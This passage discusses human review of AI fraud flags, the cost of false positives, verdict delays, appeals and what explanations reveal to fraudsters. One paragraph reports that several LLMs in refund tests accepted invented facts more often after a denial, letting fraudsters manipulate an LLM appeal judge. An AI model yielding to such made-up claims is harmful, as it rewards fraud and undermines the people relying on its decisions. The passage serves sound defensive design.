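Reviewing the 1,444 flags from the first example by hand would take about 120 hours at five minutes each. Suppose the reviewers correctly confirm 80% of the flagged bots and mistake 10% of the flagged people for bots. The site would close 136 bot accounts and 127 belonging to people, so almost half the closures would be mistakes.

If fluent reasons made them more willing to agree with the model, the reviewers might confirm the flags on 90% of the bots and 20% of the people. The site would then close 153 bot accounts and 255 people's accounts. It would catch 17 more bots, but nearly 130 more people would lose their accounts. A long run of false alarms can have the opposite effect, because tired reviewers start to dismiss flags, including correct ones.

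The harm from a mistaken flag depends on what the site does with it. Hiding a review for a few days does little harm to an honest customer. Closing a seller's account can end a business, and a bank that freezes a salary can leave someone unable to pay the rent. The same 12% precision might be acceptable for choosing which reviews to check first, but it would be indefensible for freezing money automatically. Some honest people, such as new customers, will also be wrongly flagged more often than others because they look more like fraudsters.

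Delaying the verdict slows an adaptive attacker. Eight attempts take an afternoon if the site answers at once, and eight weeks if it announces decisions once a week. But honest people wait just as long, so delays suit reviews and new listings better than wages or urgent payments. Delays are also less effective against a fraudster with many accounts, who can run the attempts in parallel.

Appeals correct some mistakes, but only for people who use them. If half of the 127 people in the first case appeal and the site restores 80% of their accounts, 51 get their accounts back and 76 don't. The site should therefore also recheck a sample of closures that nobody appealed.

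Suspects also write their own appeals. In the refund tests by Yao and colleagues, several models accepted an invented fact far more often when the customer sent it after a denial. A site that lets an LLM decide appeals could give fraudsters an easier second chance. A person who didn't make the first decision should compare the appeal with outside records, such as a courier's delivery log.

To appeal properly, people need to know why the site flagged them, but fraudsters can learn from the same explanation what to change. How much it helps them depends on the evidence the site reveals. If the site tells the owner of tidyhome_84 that the account's reviews sound templated, the owner can have an LLM rewrite them in a minute. If it says that the account shares a device with four other reviewers, a fraudster has to buy more phones, while an honest family can explain that everyone uses the same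 tablet.
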